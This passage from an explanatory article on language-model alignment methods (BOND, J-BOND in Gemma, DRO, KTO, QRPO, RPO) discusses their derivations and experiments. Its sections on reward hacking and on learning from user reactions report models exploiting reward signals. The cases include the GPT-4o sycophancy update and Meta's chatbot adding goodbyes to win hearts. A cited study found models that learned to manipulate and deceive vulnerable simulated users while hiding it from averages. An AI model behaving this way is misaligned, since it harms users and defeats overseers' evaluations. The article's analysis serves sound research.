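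*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) presents vBoN, a similar method developed at the same time as BOND. vBoN aims at the same distribution as BOND but uses only the backward divergence and a fixed N. Amini and colleagues report better results with it than with the standard KL-regularised objective. In the BOND paper's comparison on Gemma 7B, J-BOND gained more reward for a given KL divergence than vBoN with N from 4 to 512. But Sessa and colleagues ran vBoN with J-BOND's rough reward, based on two anchor answers, because estimating quantiles properly would have taken too much compute. The comparison therefore tests an adapted vBoN, which may do worse than the original.

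### Use in the Gemma models

According to the first version of the paper, Google used J-BOND in its released models Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B) and CodeGemma 1.1, a model for programming. The conference version leaves this claim out. Other records are consistent with it but don't prove it. The *Gemma* report mentions a "novel reinforcement learning algorithm" without naming it, and the credits of *RecurrentGemma* (2024) list six BOND authors, not including Severyn, under RLHF.

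Human raters compared Gemma 1.1 with Mistral 7B v0.2 on about 1,000 prompts that tested instruction following and about 400 that tested safety. With ties split evenly, the 7B Gemma model won 61.2% of the instruction-following comparisons and 63.5% of the safety comparisons, according to *Gemma*. The 2B Gemma model won 45% and 60.1%. These results show that J-BOND can produce a competitive model, but not how much of the quality came from J-BOND, because Mistral's model was trained differently from the start.

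A year later, the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 used "improved versions of BOND", according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which doesn't explain the improvements. The team combined BOND with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP, which averages the weights of several policies. Part of the reward came from human feedback, and part from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. BOND can work with any of these because it uses only the ranking of answers, although right-or-wrong rewards produce many ties. In blind comparisons by people on the Chatbot Arena website, Gemma 3's 27B model had a preliminary rating of 1338, against 1220 for Gemma 2's 27B model. Other parts of the training had also changed, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from BOND.

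*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, plus a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, but doesn't mention BOND. Google may well still use some form of the method, since Sessa, Dadashi and Hussenot are among the core contributors. Severyn appears in the longer list of contributors.

### Does using ranks prevent reward hacking?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND resists reward hacking better than standard RLHF because it uses only the ranking of answers and because its logarithmic reward puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on finding excellent ones. They ran no experiment designed to test the conjecture.

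Ranking does protect BOND against errors of scale, because doubling every reward score changes neither the order of the answers nor BOND's target. Training a reward model on West-of-N's best-and-worst pairs can exaggerate score differences, which weakens the KL penalty in standard RLHF but would do no harm in BOND.

Ranking also limits the damage from a single large error, as long as N is small. Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of the reference policy's answers by 10 points because they share some feature, and would otherwise score all answers the same. The ideal RLHF policy with τ = 1 would give the overrated answers 99.6% of the time. Best-of-16 would give them 15% of the time, whether they were overrated by 10 points or 0.1.

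But the reward model still ranks these answers first, so a larger N selects them more often. Their share rises to 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256, equivalent to six and eight exact rounds of Best-of-2. J-BOND has no fixed N to limit this rise. The logarithmic reward doesn't prevent it either, because a larger N also weakens the KL penalty, so even small differences near the top of the ranking have a large effect. The remaining protection depends on when the developer ends training.

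Research on Best-of-N sampling confirms that the danger grows with N. Sessa and colleagues, citing a 2022 study of scaling laws by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, warn that too large an N eventually causes over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps improving after real quality has stopped improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that Best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large. It also cites work showing that standard RLHF can fail despite its KL penalty if the reward model makes rare but extreme errors. Ranks should help most in that situation, so the conjecture is plausible for a moderate N.

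One remedy is to rely less on the top score, as Soft Best-of-N does by choosing among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to win. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into actions. When the dynamics were under-responsive, soft selection raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gains were about as large when the dynamics were over-responsive, but under output noise safe completion rose by only 1.3 points. No single degree of softness was best in every case. The gains are modest, and choosing actions is a very different task from writing answers.

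Another remedy is to improve the scores. WARM, which Google used for Gemma 3, is one of the methods that combine several reward models so that the errors of one count for less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. It proposes pessimism, which means marking down answers whose scores are uncertain. If pessimism improved the ranking, BOND could train on the new ranking without any other change.

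Most of this evidence is about choosing among finished answers, which a trained policy only approximates. The approximation could reduce the effect of the reward model's mistakes or add new ones. Researchers could test this directly by training with J-BOND and REINFORCE well past their best checkpoints and asking people to compare the answers at equal KL divergence.

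## DRO: learning from single ratings instead of comparisons

DRO trains the policy directly on single-rating data, in which each record holds one prompt, one answer and one score. It doesn't train a reward model, and the policy generates no new answers during training because DRO uses only those already in the data.

### Why a single rating is hard to use

A score means little without knowing what is normal for the prompt. Seven out of ten could be a poor mark for a simple recipe and an excellent one for an obscure legal question. Users' reactions also depend on the type of prompt. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart emojis that people attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use one to end a chat warmly, so a good answer about tax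 law may get none.

The formula for the best policy in RLHF contains a standard of this kind for every prompt. Writing V(x) for τ log Z(x) and rearranging gives

r(x, y) − V(x) = τ log(π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

V(x) is a break-even score. The best policy gives answers that score above V(x) more often than the reference policy does, and answers that score below it less often. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers scoring 1 and 0, with τ = 1, V = log((e + 1)/2) ≈ 0.62. The good answer scores 0.38 above break-even, so its probability rises from 50% to 50% × exp(0.38), or about 73%. A record of just one answer isn't enough to calculate V, which depends on both scores.

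DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, removes V by subtraction. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt and so have the same V, which cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

−log σ(τ log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − τ log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)))

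With one answer per prompt, there is no second answer to subtract. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a 2024 method by Ethayarajh and colleagues, learns from single answers marked good or bad. It makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. It measures both against a shared reference point, which is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The shape of its loss comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO treats Z, and therefore V, as the same for every prompt in a batch. DRO instead learns V as a function of the prompt, usually with a second neural network.

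### The squared loss

DRO turns the equation above into a regression. It looks for the policy π and the value function V that minimise

L(π, V) = ½ E[(r(x, y) − V(x) − τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)))²]

where E averages over the logged prompts and answers. The answers can come from any source, such as an older model.

Adding an easier prompt to the example shows how sharing one V across prompts would affect this loss. The new prompt's two equally likely answers score 3 and 2, so its V is 2.62. The better answer should rise to 73% on both prompts, because it scores one point more than the worse answer on each. If training used the average V of 1.62 for both, the better answer would end up at about 88% on the harder prompt and 63% on the easier one.

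Richemond and colleagues prove that the best policy and its V minimise the loss, and that no other pair does if the log covers exactly the answers that the reference policy can give. The loss is never negative, and it is zero for the best policy and its V. Any pair with zero loss must satisfy π = π₀ exp((r − V)/τ) for every answer. Since the probabilities must add up to one, V must be the true V, and π must be the best policy. Training can therefore adjust π and V separately, without enforcing the link between them.

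Ordinary user logs don't meet the condition, because most prompts in them have only one answer. Suppose the log in the first example held only the good answer. Three different policies would fit it perfectly: an unchanged policy with V = 1, one that gives the good answer 90% of the time with V = 0.41, and one that gives it 10% of the time with V = 2.61. A value network flexible enough to memorise each rating could bring the loss to zero while the policy learned nothing. DRO can learn from such a log only if the network estimates V from the ratings of similar prompts.

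### Two updates per step

DRO-V, the practical version, starts each step by taking a batch of records and computing the residual r − V − τ log(π/π₀) for each one. It then makes two updates:

1. The value network moves V(x) up if the residual is positive and down if it is negative.
2. The policy makes the answer more likely if the residual is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the example, V first moves towards the average score of 0.5, leaving a residual of +0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the bad one. As the policy shifts towards the good answer, V rises to 0.62 and both residuals shrink to zero.

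Leaving the value function V out of DRO would change the result, even though V resembles the baseline that many reinforcement learning methods subtract from rewards to reduce noise. In those methods, the policy writes the answers, so each answer appears in proportion to its probability and the baseline's effects cancel out on average. DRO learns from logged answers, which appear at other rates, so V's effects don't cancel. If the two answers in the example were equally common in the log, training without V would bring the good answer's probability to about 66% instead of 73%.

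An inaccurate V also distorts the policy. Richemond and colleagues show that if training holds V fixed, the log-probability of any answer differs from its ideal value by at most

(2/τ) · max |(V^π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

Here V^π is the value function that best fits the resulting policy, and μ is the distribution of logged answers. An error in V does no harm when the policy matches μ. The harm it can do grows as the policy moves away from μ, and is larger when τ is small.

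The effect of DRO's penalty on change also depends on how far the policy is from the logged answers. The penalty is the squared log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, averaged over logged answers, and it has the same effect as a KL penalty only if the policy wrote those answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a similar penalty inside DPO worked like a KL penalty near the reference policy, but further away it could raise the probability of answers that nobody had rated. This might be less of a problem for DRO because each answer has a fixed target, whereas DPO can widen the gap between two answers by making both less likely.

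### Tests on UltraFeedback

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They rescaled the ratings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Google's PaLM 2 then compared the trained models' answers on 5,000 test prompts. The table shows how often PaLM 2 picked the answer from the first model named.

| Comparison | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|
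| DRO-V over the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO over the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V over KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO-V beat KTO at both model sizes by far more than the standard deviations of about one point, but its lead was smaller for the larger model. The team kept the best of three values of τ for KTO, and describes DRO-V's τ = 1 as a default chosen without a search. A later test of the same three values for DRO-V found that 1 was best for DRO-V too (70.5% at τ = 0.1, 78.9% at 1 and 76.6% at 5), so neither method had an advantage in tuning.

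DRO-V learned from the ratings themselves, whereas KTO needs each answer labeled good or bad. The researchers therefore labeled an answer good for KTO if its rating was above the average of its batch. This conversion ignores what rating is normal for the prompt, so a weak answer to an easy prompt can still be labeled good.

An ablation with 10,000 training steps tested whether V needs its own network and whether it needs to vary within a batch. The figures are win rates over the starting model.

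| | One V for the whole batch | V varies within the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and V share a network | 57.6% | 55.5% |
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |

Using separate networks helped most, adding 15 to 21 points, but it requires training and storing a second large model. Letting V vary within the batch added another 4.5 points. On the 770M model, DRO-V did better than KTO's best result even with one V for the whole batch. KTO's shared baseline therefore explains only part of why it did worse than DRO-V, and the loss of detail in its labels may explain some of the rest.

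The comparison omits DPO, the more important baseline. UltraFeedback has several rated answers per prompt, so the team could have turned the same ratings into preference pairs and trained a model with DPO. Without that test, the results don't show how much quality a developer loses by not collecting pairs. PaLM 2 was also the only judge. Richemond and colleagues attribute its preferences to a mix of helpfulness and concision, but some of their samples suggest otherwise. Asked to label a product review good or bad, the DRO-V model wrote a long paragraph about the reviewer's ambivalence, while the KTO model answered "Good Review".

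### From GPT-4's ratings to users' thumbs

The argument for DRO is that thumbs-up data from users is abundant, but the experiments used none of it. They used UltraFeedback, which has four GPT-4 ratings per prompt, making V much easier to learn than it would be from a user log. GPT-4 also rated every answer, whereas users choose when to react. DRO-V was never trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The experiments show that the loss works on dense, consistent scores, which a developer could also have used to make comparison pairs.

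Random errors in users' ratings may not be a serious problem, since a squared loss fits averages, in which such errors partly cancel. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *CharacterFlywheel*, which trained reward models on pairs that three paid annotators at Meta had judged. A model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair reached 70.96% accuracy on pairs with unanimous verdicts, and a model trained only on unanimous verdicts reached 70.86%.

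Biases that users share don't cancel out when their ratings are averaged. If users tend to reward flattery, the average rating of a flattering answer is too high, and DRO trains the policy to reproduce that average. In standard RLHF, developers can test the reward model for such a bias before they use it, or combine it with other reward models. DRO has no reward model, so the policy learns any bias in the ratings unless someone corrects the data first.

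### What happens when models learn from users' reactions

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the most detailed public test. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, counting every message without a heart as a negative. They added its score to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the resulting models with a baseline in live tests of at least a million prompts each.

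With a small weight on hearts, the heart rate rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With three times that weight, the heart rate rose by 28%, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The model's tone became more cheerful, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations, every reply included a goodbye. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart in the training data, so the policy had learned a real pattern that had little to do with quality.

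The heart model also gave lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate for the lower refusal scores. A developer using DRO on the same data would need to build a similar correction into the ratings.

Meta's researchers were more cautious with their character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user signals, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the person kept chatting. They used only the predictions for thumbs-up and continued chatting, and only to select examples for fine-tuning. Although Meta had millions of users to learn from, it still paid trained annotators for the comparisons behind the main reward, because the user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

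OpenAI had a public failure with such data in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

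The episode isn't a test of DRO, because thumbs data was only one of several changes in that update and OpenAI used it as one reward among many. But it shows that the usual checks can miss this kind of failure. Users in small trials liked the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

Simulations suggest that the harm can also be hard to see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

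One response is to predict several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, as *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) does, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and reward or penalise it separately. DRO could use a score that combines these predictions, but someone would first have to build the models that produce it.

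### Later methods for single scores

Later researchers kept DRO's regression but looked for other ways to obtain V. Trajectory balance, a closely related squared loss, comes from work on generative flow networks, which learn to produce outputs with probability proportional to a reward. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) applies this loss to language models and replaces the learned Z with an estimate from the current batch. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends trajectory balance to a family of losses for on-policy and logged data.

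In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) make V known in advance by replacing each score with the reward quantile that BOND also uses. Z then equals τ(exp(1/τ) − 1) for every prompt. At τ = 0.1, this gives V ≈ 0.77, so training favours answers above the 77th percentile. By comparison, if the raw scores followed a normal curve, a reasonable estimate of Z from them at τ = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

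QRPO did well against methods that use pairs or score differences. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback prompts, QRPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 49.8%, against 39.4% for DPO. With a Mistral model, the two tied at 38.8%. On LeetCode programming problems, code from the QRPO model passed 32.7% of tests, against 30.2% for DPO. These results support DRO's premise that a model can learn as much from a single score as from a comparison.

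But QRPO needs a reward model or an automatic test to score extra answers from the reference policy (between one and 20 per prompt in the experiments), so it can't learn from a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Matrenok and colleagues didn't compare QRPO with DRO, because DRO trains two networks jointly and has no open implementation.

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, compared DRO directly with their own method, RPO, which calculates V from all the rated answers to a prompt. They trained six models with up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results. The judges preferred RPO to DRO in 82% to 90% of comparisons on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, but in only 49% to 60% on four other benchmarks. The policy trained with DRO also moved steadily further from the reference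 policy, especially with Llama and Qwen models, which suggests the joint training can become unstable.

RPO's large lead over DRO on UltraFeedback is probably not a fair measure of DRO. RPO beat DRO about as often as it beat plain supervised fine-tuning (88.9% and 88.6% for Mistral, as judged by GPT-4o), which would suggest that DRO added almost nothing to fine-tuning. But on the other benchmarks, DRO came much closer to RPO than fine-tuning did.

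RPO's formula for V may explain part of the gap. Faye and colleagues multiply exp(r/τ) for each rated answer by that answer's probability under the reference policy and add the results, instead of averaging exp(r/τ) over the rated answers. The target probabilities of the rated answers then sum to one, so any other answer has a target of zero. RPO in effect trains the policy to imitate the rated answers, favouring those with higher scores, which should help most on prompts like those in the dataset. If a prompt has only one rated answer, as in most user logs, that answer's target would be 100% even if the user had given it a thumbs-down.
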